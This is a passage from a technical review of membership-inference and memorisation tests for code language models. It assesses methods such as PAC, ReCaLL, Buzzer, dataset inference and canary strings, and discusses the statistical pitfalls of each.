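Length probably explains much of this. The members average 14 lines and the non-members 25. A longer function gives the model more context and repeats more of its own names, so its average loss tends to be lower. The zlib ratio also falls with length by construction. Picking the shorter function as the member, without using the model at all, might do just as well. If the lengths in each group followed an exponential distribution, that rule would have an AUC of 25.34 / (14.03 + 25.34) = 0.64.

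### Which way does SynPrune's score point?

The comparison with reversed loss is fair only if SynPrune also treats high loss as a sign of membership. According to the printed formula, it does, because the score is the average loss of the kept tokens and SynPrune predicts "member" when the score is above a threshold. This is the opposite of the usual assumption that members have lower loss, which the paper states when it introduces loss as a baseline.

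SynPrune missed 0% to 19% of the members with up to 55 tokens, but 66% to 87% of the longer ones. This fits the printed direction, because short functions tend to have a high average loss and a rule that flags high loss would catch them.

Other figures don't fit the formula. The best thresholds were between 0.0037 and 0.025. A function has an average loss below 0.025 only if the model gives its kept tokens a typical probability of at least 97.5%, so by the printed formula practically every function would count as a member. The experiments must have used a different calculation. One guess is that it divided by the number of tokens twice, which would produce values of about this size and also give short functions high scores.

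The effect of individual rules is also hard to believe. Leaving out the rules for simple statements such as `import` lowered the AUC by 0.016 to 0.060, although these rules cover only 321 tokens in the 2,000 functions. Leaving them out keeps a token or two more in at most 321 functions, which should hardly change the ranking.

The paper links to its code, which should show whether SynPrune treats low or high loss as a sign of membership. If it uses low loss, removing the tokens forced by grammar raised the average AUC from 0.40 to 0.60. For that to happen, grammar would probably have to fix a much larger share of the non-members' tokens than of the members', and the paper reports that share only for the whole benchmark. If it uses high loss, as printed, SynPrune would probably score below 0.5 on CodeSnitch, where the members had the lower loss. Either way, the published results are not good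 evidence that pruning syntax helps.

### Comparing a file with altered copies of itself

A low loss can mean that a file is easy to predict. One way to correct for this is to compare the model's predictions on the file with its predictions on slightly altered copies, which should be about as difficult but were not in the training data. PAC (polarized augment calibration), a general method for language models, makes this comparison using its own measure, the gap in confidence between the tokens the model predicted most and least confidently.

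PAC score = gap for the file − average gap for the altered copies

Koohestani and colleagues tested PAC on Java files from The Heap, with five altered copies of each file. These are the AUCs for files with an exact match in the training collections:

| Model | Loss | PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Mellum 4B | 0.629 | 0.712 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.634 | 0.678 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 0.622 | 0.662 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.572 | 0.579 |

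PAC did better than loss on all four models, and clearly better on the three that specialise in code. Both methods worked best on small and medium-sized files and worst on very large ones, but PAC's performance dropped less. On large files, PAC's AUC on StarCoder2 was 0.630, while loss scored 0.522, close to guessing. Files with a simple structure were also easier to classify, partly because small files usually have simple structures.

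The share of letters and digits in a file, which is high when it has many comments and long names, also made a clear difference. PAC's AUC on StarCoder2 rose from 0.641 for files with a fairly high share to 0.721 for those with the highest. Koohestani and colleagues suggest that models memorise the parts of code that resemble natural language more easily. But the members and non-members probably also differ in vocabulary, as the similar Java files in Jónsson's thesis did. Such a difference would affect any score most in files full of words, so it could also explain the rise.

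PAC makes its altered copies by swapping tokens at random. This does limited harm to prose, but it breaks the syntax of code. In the currency function `load_rates`, a swap might put `return` where an equals sign belongs, which is invalid Python. The model would then give the copy a low probability just because it is broken, so that probability would be a poor measure of how difficult the original was. Longer files suffer more damage, and Koohestani and colleagues suspect that this is why PAC performs worse on them.

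Their remedy, AST-PAC, parses the file and exchanges only pieces of the same grammatical kind, such as two literals or two variable declarations. (AST stands for abstract syntax tree, the structure a parser builds from code.) In `load_rates`, it could exchange `","` and `1.0825`. The function would still parse, although it would crash when run. The number of exchanges depends on how many pieces have a partner of the same kind:

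exchanges = 0.3 × (pieces with a partner) / 2, rounded down, but at least 1

A file with 200 such pieces gets 30 exchanges and a file with eight gets one. If no piece has a partner, the algorithm returns the file unchanged, so the score is zero whether or not the model trained on the file.

As this suggests, AST-PAC improved as files grew, while PAC declined, but it changed small files too little to be useful. It also did worse than PAC on files rich in words and names, because it leaves most comments and identifiers unchanged. Koohestani and colleagues call the results preliminary and give no overall AUC for AST-PAC, so its overall performance can't be compared directly with that of PAC or loss. They propose combining the two methods' alterations and adjusting the amount of alteration to file size.

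On CodeSnitch, a related method had an average AUC of 0.574 and did not beat perplexity. It masks parts of a function, has a small code model fill the gaps, and compares the original's loss with the average loss of the altered versions. Li and colleagues give the example of a function called `add` in which `a + b` is replaced by `a - b`. This suggests why the method has difficulty, since an `add` function that subtracts is less predictable than the original for any competent model. A small edit can make code wrong, and the loss on a wrong copy is not a fair measure of how hard the original was to predict.

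### ReCaLL: putting other code in front

Only ReCaLL clearly beat perplexity on CodeSnitch. It adds a prefix to each function and leaves the function itself unchanged. Li and colleagues removed twelve non-members from the test and used them as prefixes for the remaining functions.

ReCaLL score = loss with the prefix − loss without it

A high score suggests membership. For example, if the prefix lowers the loss of an unseen function from 1.20 to 0.90 and raises that of a member from 0.80 to 0.85, their scores are −0.30 and +0.05. The paper gives two contradictory explanations of why this should work. The one that agrees with the formula is that the prefix helps with non-members and disrupts what the model has memorised. The other is that the prefix lowers the loss of members more than that of non-members.

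ReCaLL's average AUC on Python was 0.796, ranging from 0.741 to 0.830 across the eight models. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 28.1% of members, so a flag would multiply the odds of membership by 5.6, raising a 10% chance to 38%. A flag from perplexity would raise it to 19%.

However, the prefixes came from the same pool as the non-members. Code from 2024 that uses a new library will be easier to predict after other code from 2024 that uses it. A model could pick up the new names from the prefix even if it had trained on neither group, and ReCaLL would still separate members from non-members. Li and colleagues found signs of this, as some sequences of four or more tokens from the prefixes also occurred in the non-members but none occurred in the members.

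Li and colleagues then took prefixes from other repositories, chosen by the same criteria. The longer shared sequences disappeared, and the AUC on StarCoder2 7B was 0.829 instead of 0.830. This makes it unlikely that ReCaLL depends on long passages shared with the prefix. It doesn't rule out an effect of date, because the new prefixes were as recent as the old ones and could still share short sequences and general habits with the non-members. Li and colleagues accept that their experiment doesn't isolate that effect. A better test would use a prefix of old code that the model never saw, such as code from the held-out half of a random split.

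Several results suggest that date, or something that goes with it, matters a lot. With non-members from late 2025, ReCaLL's average fell from 0.786 to 0.679, although the models and members were unchanged. On the C++ functions, where perplexity was almost useless, ReCaLL reached 0.857 on StarCoder2 7B, higher than on Python. When Li and colleagues renamed the variables of the C++ members and rewrote about a fifth of their lines, ReCaLL still scored 0.824. This is much easier to explain if the score comes mostly from the non-members, which the researchers had not changed, than if it depends on memorised text. ReCaLL also scored 0.801 and 0.813 on the two CodeLlama models, which have no documented link to the members.

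ReCaLL may still detect membership, but its advantage over perplexity may come largely from recognising recent code. That would not help a developer test an old private function.

### Classifiers trained on known members

Another group of methods uses a trained classifier instead of a fixed formula. The tester collects code that is known to be in the training data and code that is known not to be, measures how the model responds to each, and trains the classifier to tell the responses apart. If the tester doesn't know which code was in the model's training data, they can train a second model, called a shadow or surrogate model, on code they have chosen and use its responses to train the classifier.

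The papers that introduced these methods report the following AUCs:

| Method | What the tester needs | Model | Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotcha | 20% of the training data, a similar model | CodeGPT | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Buzzer | Similar data, the model's architecture | CodeLlama 7B | 0.979 | 0.670 |
| Buzzer | The same | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.721 | 0.501 |
| AdvPrompt-MIA | 20% of the training data | CodeLlama 7B, HumanEval | 0.97 | 0.48 |
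| AdvPrompt-MIA | The same | CodeLlama 7B, APPS | 0.95 | 0.58 |

In every row, the researchers had trained the model further on the members shortly before the test.

Gotcha, the Java classifier by Yang and colleagues, appeared earlier as evidence that perplexity misses usable information. The tester trains a surrogate model on the known fifth of the data, trains the classifier on the surrogate's completions, and then applies the classifier to the real model's completions. The AUC was 0.89 when only 10% of the data was known, and 0.81 when the surrogate was an older type of neural network.

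The comparison slightly understates how well perplexity performs. Yang and colleagues labelled the half of the files with the lowest perplexity as members, so the AUC they report for perplexity equals the accuracy of those labels. If the scores follow bell curves, an accuracy of 0.58 corresponds to a true AUC of about 0.61, still far below Gotcha's 0.98. Differences between the samples don't explain the gap either, since a version of Gotcha that was given the code but not the model's completions scored only 0.60.

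Two other findings are puzzling, though. Gotcha worked equally well whether the model had made one pass over the files or ten, although memorisation normally grows with repetition. Its AUC also dropped to 0.59 when the model produced its completions by sampling instead of beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and picks the most probable. This happened at every sampling setting, including one with so little randomness that the model would nearly always choose the most probable token. Those completions should look much like the ones from beam search, so it is unclear what the classifier had learned to recognise.

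*Code Membership Inference for Detecting Unauthorized Data Use* (Zhang, Li and Ji, 2023) offers cleaner evidence. Its method, Buzzer, uses losses instead of completions. It divides the model's loss on a piece of code by the loss of a calibration model, which has the same architecture but was trained on other samples from the same dataset. A classifier trained on a shadow model then uses the result to decide whether the code was in the training data. A text classifier did no better than chance at separating members from non-members (an AUC of 0.500), so Buzzer's success is unlikely to be due to a difference in vocabulary.

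On DeepSeek-Coder, most of Buzzer's advantage over perplexity came from its calibration model. Without calibration, its AUC fell from 0.721 to 0.514, close to perplexity's 0.501. The loss did contain some evidence of training, but differences in difficulty between the samples obscured it. That evidence was stronger on CodeLlama, where Buzzer reached an AUC of 0.809 without calibration. At a 1% false positive rate, the full method identified 83% of the CodeLlama members, compared with 8.5% for perplexity.

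AdvPrompt-MIA, from *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests how stable a model's completion is when the prompt changes. The method gives the model the start of a function and then eleven altered versions that behave the same way. The alterations include loops that never run, unused variables, new names and debugging messages. If the model has memorised the function, its completion should stay close to the true one despite these changes. A classifier uses 27 measurements of how similar the completions are to the true code and how their perplexity changes.

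The HumanEval test used a random split, but it had only 82 members, and the tester already knew about 16 of them. The APPS test is much larger, but its members come from the benchmark's training part and its non-members from its test part. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether a classifier could separate the two without the model. In the method's favour, a classifier trained on one benchmark also worked on the other, so it can't have relied only on the vocabulary of one dataset. On CodeLlama, it scored 0.94 when trained on APPS and tested on HumanEval, and 0.78 in the opposite direction.

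Jiang and colleagues also ran Gotcha on the fine-tuned CodeLlama, where it scored only 0.58 and 0.56. They attribute the low scores to the surrogate having too little data to imitate a much larger model.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Fine-tuning is a favourable setting for all these methods, because it normally leaves a stronger trace than pretraining. Jiang and colleagues made five passes over at most 5,000 problems and tested the model straight afterwards. They leave pretraining to future work, but CodeSnitch supplies a comparison on nearly the same models. These are the AUCs of AdvPrompt-MIA:

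| Model | Fine-tuned, HumanEval | Fine-tuned, APPS | Pretrained, CodeSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.620 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B (6.7B on CodeSnitch) | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.496 |

AdvPrompt-MIA averaged 0.565 over all eight models on CodeSnitch, below plain perplexity. This is a poor result for a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on labelled CodeSnitch functions, since it could have learned to exploit the fact that the non-members were newer. It reached 0.833 on StarCoder2 7B for functions of 100 to 200 tokens, where perplexity was weakest, but fell to 0.559 in the next length band, and the paper doesn't explain why.

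CodeMI, the main method of *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, did worse still. This is the study in which perplexity did worse than guessing on StarCoder. For each position in the code, CodeMI records how high the true next token ranks in the model's predictions, so it can work with a completion tool that shows only a short ranked list. A classifier learns from shadow models which patterns of ranks suggest membership. CodeMI was right 84.2% of the time on the old-style LSTM network and 73.0% of the time on CodeGPT, but the study found membership hard to detect on the larger CodeGen and StarCoder models. On CodeSnitch, with two small CodeGPT models as shadows, CodeMI averaged 0.511 and caught no members at a 5% false positive rate.

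These methods may still be useful to a company that suspects a supplier of fine-tuning a model on its private code, especially if the company already knows some of the fine-tuning data, but they are of little use to a developer who wonders whether her repository was in a large pretraining dataset.

### Reference models

Buzzer's calibration model is an example of a more general idea. To find out whether a loss is low because of training, compare it with the loss of a model that is similar in every way except that it never saw the code. On CodeSnitch, Li and colleagues used a cheap substitute, a smaller model from the same family:

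| Model (reference) | Perplexity | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B (3B) | 0.608 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (1.3B) | 0.593 | 0.585 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (1.3B) | 0.634 | 0.656 |
| CodeLlama 13B (7B) | 0.653 | 0.494 |

The reference score averaged 0.583, compared with 0.622 for perplexity on the same four models. One reason is that the smaller model was usually trained on the same files, so subtracting its loss removes some of the evidence of membership as well as the effect of the code's difficulty. Another possible reason, suggested by Li and colleagues, is that larger models improve on familiar and unfamiliar code by similar amounts.

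The reference score did best on the largest DeepSeek-Coder model, which has a documented link to a source of the members, and was no better than guessing on CodeLlama, which has none. This would be expected if the reference score tracked membership while perplexity tracked the age of the code. However, model size could also explain the result. The largest DeepSeek-Coder, with 33 billion parameters, is 25 times the size of its reference model, while the larger CodeLlama is less than twice the size of its own, so there was far less difference to measure. Four models are too few to separate these explanations.

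The thorough version of the idea is the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini, Chien and colleagues proposed in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The tester trains many reference models, some with the example in their data and some without, and asks which group the real model resembles:

ratio = probability of the observed loss among models trained with x / probability of it among models trained without x

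Suppose a function's loss averages 0.9 in models trained on it and 1.0 in models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. An observed loss of 0.85 is then 2.7 times as likely if the model being tested was trained on the function. Each function gets its own comparison, so a routine loop doesn't look like a member just because it is easy to predict, or an eccentric script like a non-member just because it is hard.

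Such an attack is far too expensive for a developer, since each reference model needs its own training run, but it indicates how well a score could do. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied it to models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on web text. The attack did better than guessing, but in realistic training conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7. Results could differ for larger models and for code, so 0.7 is not an upper limit for the models in CodeSnitch. Still, it would be surprising if ReCaLL's AUC of 0.796 there reflected membership alone, since ReCaLL used a dozen prefixes and no reference models.

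## What stronger evidence can show that a model was trained on or memorised code?

Besides scoring her code to test whether a model trained on it, a developer can look for the code in the training data, try to make the model reproduce it, pool the scores of many functions, or mark the code before she publishes it. These options need different kinds of access and support different claims.

### Searching the training data

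If a model's makers publish their training data, searching it shows whether the model was trained on a piece of code far more reliably than any score, and doesn't require the model. After searching StarCoder's data, Zhou and colleagues removed the duplicates they found and released cleaned versions of the benchmarks. They chose StarCoder partly because a leak there also affects models built from it or trained on the same data.

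A cruder search looks only for the repository. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) used a public lookup tool to search three versions of The Stack for the repositories in five benchmarks of real bugs. The table gives the share of each benchmark's repositories that they found.

| Benchmark | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
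| Defects4J (Java) | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| BugsInPy (Python) | 94.1% | 64.7% | 64.7% |
| BugsC++ | 60.9% | 60.9% | 65.2% |
| GitBug-Java | 61.1% | 42.6% | 38.9% |
| SWEBench-Lite (Python) | 83.3% | 91.7% | 83.3% |

The answer can depend heavily on the version of the dataset, so a tester has to know which one the model's makers used. The lookups may also contain errors, since version 2.1 shouldn't contain more of BugsC++ than version 2.0 does. Version 2.1 is version 2.0 without the code whose owners had opted out.

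Finding the repository in the dataset doesn't establish that the model saw a particular file. A bug fix may be newer than the dataset, and the developers may filter the data again before training, as StarCoder2's developers did. A failed search is even weaker evidence that the model didn't see the file, because an exact search misses edited copies and the model may have trained on other data that outsiders can't search. Even a confirmed match shows only that the file was in the training data, not that the model memorised it.

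### Making the model reproduce the code

The direct test for memorisation is to prompt the model with the start of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest, as in studies of discoverable memorisation. The test needs only the model's text output, so it also works on commercial models. A long, distinctive match shows that the model memorised the passage, and therefore that some copy of it was in the training data.

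Published extraction rates depend on how the samples were chosen. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) recovered 47% of their Python samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B, but they had selected those samples for being easy to extract. They took 150-token passages from files with at least five copies on GitHub and gave the first 100 tokens to CodeGen-2B-Mono, a smaller model from the same family. They kept 1,000 passages for which it produced the last 50 tokens exactly, then tested a range of models using only the middle 50 tokens as the prompt. They also had to presume that the passages were in the training data. The 47% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of its training data the model can reproduce.

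The same experiment illustrates why a model's failure to reproduce code doesn't show that the code was absent from its training data. The smaller model had completed all 1,000 passages with a 100-token prompt, but only 30% of them with a 50-token prompt. In a comparison of 13 models that included this one, about 40% of the passages were not completed by any model.

Later training can also hide evidence that a model was trained on particular code. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested StarCoder2-15B on 1,000 Java passages that each had more than three duplicates in the training collection. With a 250-token prompt, the model reproduced 54.9% of them. After fine-tuning on 20,000 other Java files, it reproduced 23.5%.

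A model can reproduce memorised code again after seeming to forget it. With a 100-token prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version reproduced 39.5% of the test passages before fine-tuning, 1.5% after one pass over the fine-tuning files and 11.0% after the second. Those files did not contain the test passages, so the model must have retained some that it failed to reproduce after the first pass. A commercial tool may also filter out copied code before the user sees it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that Copilot has such a filter, though a fairly weak one.

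A model may also reproduce code that it was not trained on. Salerno and colleagues took their fine-tuning files from The Heap, excluding near-duplicates of The Stack. StarCoder2-15B should therefore not have been trained on these files before fine-tuning, yet it could already complete some of the passages. The first three "before" figures are calculated from the gains that the paper reports.

| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning files | Reproduced before fine-tuning | Reproduced after three passes |
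|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

Most of the matches before fine-tuning were probably licences. Of the 120 passages with three copies that the smallest StarCoder2 model completed at that stage, 107 were licence text. The increase in matches after fine-tuning is good evidence of what fine-tuning added. But someone whose code may have been in the original training data rarely has an earlier version of the model to compare with.

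A rough formula helps to judge a match when no earlier version exists. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, estimate the chance that a model which never saw the passage would still produce it:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

Suppose that grammar and habit fix 45 of the 50 tokens in a continuation, and the other five each have two plausible values. There are then 32 possible continuations, so a model that hadn't memorised the passage would still match it about 3% of the time. If 20 of the tokens each had ten plausible values, there would be 10²⁰ continuations, and chance would not plausibly explain a match. For code, the number of arbitrary choices in a passage therefore matters much more than its length. This calculation also assumes that all the continuations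 are about equally likely. Programmers and models mostly pick the conventional one, so a match on routine code is even weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

### Why a score alone is not proof

Zhang and colleagues argue that membership scores can't give convincing proof to a third party, such as a judge, because nobody can establish the scores' false positive rate. For a given function, that rate is the chance that a model trained on everything except the function would give it a score that suggests membership just as strongly. Measuring the rate directly would mean retraining the model many times without the function, which an outsider can't do.

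Testers instead score other functions on the one model they have and count the false positives, which can give a very different rate. Suppose half of all training runs without a certain function would produce a model that happens to give it a low loss, while the comparison functions always get a high loss. The tester would measure a false positive rate of zero, although the real rate for this function is 50%.

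The comparison is valid if the owner picked the published text at random from a set of candidates and the choice had no other influence on the training data. A model that didn't train on the published text then has no reason to favour it over the others. If the tester flags it only when it ranks among the k most member-like candidates,

false positive rate ≤ k / number of candidates

Code written after the training cutoff doesn't meet this condition, because its distribution differs from that of earlier code. Comparing samples from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem, but only helps owners whose code dates from that time. The official cutoff may also be wrong, or the model's makers may have collected that kind of data much earlier, in which case none of the samples presumed to be in the training data are in it.

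Unpublished drafts look more promising, but a final version usually differs in quality from its drafts. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still prefer that name to the rejected ones, because it appears in reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. Similarly, if a popular library's developer had picked the name `load_rates` at random, other people's programs would call it, and a model could learn the name from those programs.

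The argument is about proof, so a score can still slightly change someone's estimate of whether a model was trained on or memorised the code. Zhang and colleagues also accept using scores to sort a model's outputs before a more careful check, since the check catches the false alarms.

### Pooling weak scores over a repository

A score that barely beats guessing on one function may still be useful over hundreds. *LLM Dataset Inference* proposes a test for a whole collection. The owner supplies published texts that the model may have trained on, and private texts from the same source that it cannot have seen. The test then works as follows:

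1. Split the published texts and the private texts into two parts each, A and B.
2. Calculate 52 membership scores for every text in the A parts.
3. Fit a linear model that weights these scores to tell published texts from private ones.
4. Apply the weights to the B parts and use a t-test to check whether the published texts look more member-like on average.

Using separate texts for the last step prevents the weights from succeeding just by fitting accidents in the first sample. The result is a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had trained on neither group. The method repeats the test with ten random splits and combines the results:

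combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The paper counts a combined p-value below 0.1 as a detection. This is stricter than it sounds, because ten p-values of 0.05 combine to 0.40. Ten equal p-values would each have to be about 0.01 or lower to combine to less than 0.1.

A simple calculation shows why pooling helps. If training shifts a score by d standard deviations and each group has n independent texts, the test statistic is about

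z = d × √(n / 2)

A shift of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of only 0.53. With 100 texts per group, z is 0.7 and the p-value is 0.24, which is negligible evidence. With 1,000 texts per group, z is 2.2 and the p-value is 0.013.

Pooling equally magnifies any other difference between the groups. On CodeSnitch, replacing the original non-members with code from 2026 shifted perplexity by about 0.62 standard deviations. With 100 functions in each group, a shift of that size gives a p-value of about 1 in 170,000, even if the model trained on neither group.

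The paper tested the method on 20 parts of the Pile with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. With 1,000 texts per group, the method detected the training data in every part, and it raised no false alarms when both groups came from held-out data. The Pile includes GitHub code, but the paper does not discuss results for code separately, and it did not test the method on an individual repository. In a harder test, *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) applied the method to a one-billion-parameter model that had trained once on four question-answering benchmarks. When the private texts were unseen questions from the same benchmarks, the method detected two of the four.

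A developer would also struggle to find suitable private code, because her unreleased code is probably newer, less finished or written for another purpose. Holding back a random share of functions before release would solve this, but the published program might not run without them. Functions from one repository also share names and coding style, so a t-test that assumes they are independent will overstate the evidence. This similarity can also hide a real effect, because a model trained on the published functions may predict the private ones well too.

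The test requires access to the model's loss on each text. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, would get this access from the model's makers.

### Marks placed before publication

To create a valid comparison, a code owner can generate, for example, 1,000 random strings before she publishes, put one chosen at random in a comment and keep the rest secret. Later she ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. If the published string is among the ten lowest, she can conclude that the model was trained on it, with a false positive rate of at most 1%, or 0.1% if it is the lowest. Zhang and colleagues call such a string a canary and consider this test sound, provided that the string is meaningless and unlikely to influence anything else people publish.

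Canaries suit code fairly well, because an owner can put a random string in a comment without affecting how the program runs. But people who fork the repository copy its comments too, so a positive result shows only that the model trained on the original or a copy. Data cleaning could also remove the string, since it can look like the keys and passwords that StarCoder2's developers redacted. A single copy may be too few to detect, so an owner would do better to put the same string in many files. Planted passages were much easier to detect after ten copies than after one.

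Rastogi and colleagues mark the wording itself. A language model writes several paraphrases of each text, and each paraphrase carries a watermark made with a different secret key. The key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary the model slightly favours at each position. The owner publishes one paraphrase and keeps the others private. To test a model, she calculates for each text

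difference = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

and uses a paired t-test to check whether the differences are below zero on average. Comparing versions of the same text removes most of the variation in difficulty that weakens ordinary scores.

They tested this on the same model and four benchmarks, each making up less than 0.001% of the added training data. Perplexity, the zlib ratio and Min-K% probability all had AUCs of about 0.5, but the paired test gave p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. Without the watermark, the paired test still gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. It gave no false positives at the usual 0.05 threshold, either on a model that hadn't seen the benchmarks or on questions kept out of the training data.

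They leave code to future work, and code would be harder to watermark than prose. Grammar fixes many of the tokens, and later uses of a name have to match the first. The watermark would have to go mainly into comments, new names and the choice between equivalent statements. Other programs may depend on the names of public functions, so the owner can't freely change those. When authors reviewed 40 watermarked abstracts of their own papers, 12 needed edits. A similar flaw in a program could be a bug, so the owner would have to test every version.

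Another method for prose, *LexiMark* (German, Antebi and colleagues, 2025), replaces the least predictable words in each sentence with even less predictable synonyms. About six marked records were enough for a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. The nearest equivalent in code would be to choose unusual variable names, which a renaming tool could undo. At least one scheme, CoProtector (cited by Al-Kaswan and colleagues), does target code. It uses data poisoning, in which the owner plants samples intended to affect any model that trains on them.

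Rastogi and colleagues also reply to the argument about proof. They agree that comparison texts collected afterwards are unsound, but believe their own method meets the standard. The public and private versions come from the same process and have the same meaning, so if publication influences the model, it should make all the versions more familiar to it. This reasoning works for reviews and discussions, which repeat a text's ideas, but not for verbatim copies, which repeat only the public wording. The reply is therefore weaker for code, which is often copied. A low p-value would still be good evidence that the model trained on the published wording from some source, which may be all the owner needs to show.

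None of these marks can help with code that is already public.

### A search for leaked bug benchmarks

Ramos and colleagues combined several kinds of evidence to find out whether models had memorised the solutions in their five bug benchmarks. Besides looking up the repositories, they measured each model's loss on the corrected files and its 5-gram accuracy, the share of test points at which the model predicts the next five tokens exactly. For comparison, they used files from GitHub repositories created in 2024. These are the Java results for four of the nine models:

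| Model | Loss: Defects4J | Loss: GitBug-Java | Loss: new code | 5-gram accuracy: Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy: GitBug-Java | 5-gram accuracy: new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 45% | 41% |

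There is strong evidence that CodeGen-Multi memorised code from Defects4J. Its loss on Defects4J is less than a fifth of its loss on new code, and a difference in coding style is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Given the start of one corrected function, it also reproduced the next dozen lines exactly, including a programmer's informal comments. This exact copy is better evidence than average loss or average accuracy on five-token sequences, since models correctly predicted nearly half of those sequences even in the new code.

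But the averages don't show that CodeGen-Multi memorised the bug fixes. A fix usually changes only a few lines, so a model trained only on the faulty version would also have a low loss on the corrected file. Take a file of 5,000 tokens with a 30-token fix. If the model's loss is 3 on the fix and 0.15 on the rest, the average for the file is still only 0.167. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and report seeing models output corrected files verbatim in several cases. Comparing the loss on just the changed lines, before and after the fix, would be a more direct test.

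For the other models, the evidence is much weaker. The paper's full results show that Defects4J did not have the lowest loss on four of the nine models, although the text says it had the lowest on all of them. CodeGemma, for example, had a slightly lower loss on the new Python code. The researchers accept that the new repositories may simply be harder to predict. Some files in those repositories also seemed to be adapted from older ones.

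The results don't establish their further conclusion that newer models trained on more data, such as Llama 3.1, memorise less. StarCoder2 trained on The Stack v2, which contains 80% of the Defects4J repositories, yet its 5-gram accuracy was only four percentage points higher on Defects4J than on new code. A model can therefore show a small gap even when most of the benchmark's repositories were in its training data. The accuracy measure also counts near-matches as errors, as it did when Llama 3.1 70B produced the right code with an extra line break.

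Their least convincing advice is that researchers can use BugsInPy and BugsC++ with a relatively low risk of leakage. They base this on losses and accuracies close to those for newer code, but about 65% of the repositories in each benchmark are in the latest version of The Stack that they checked.
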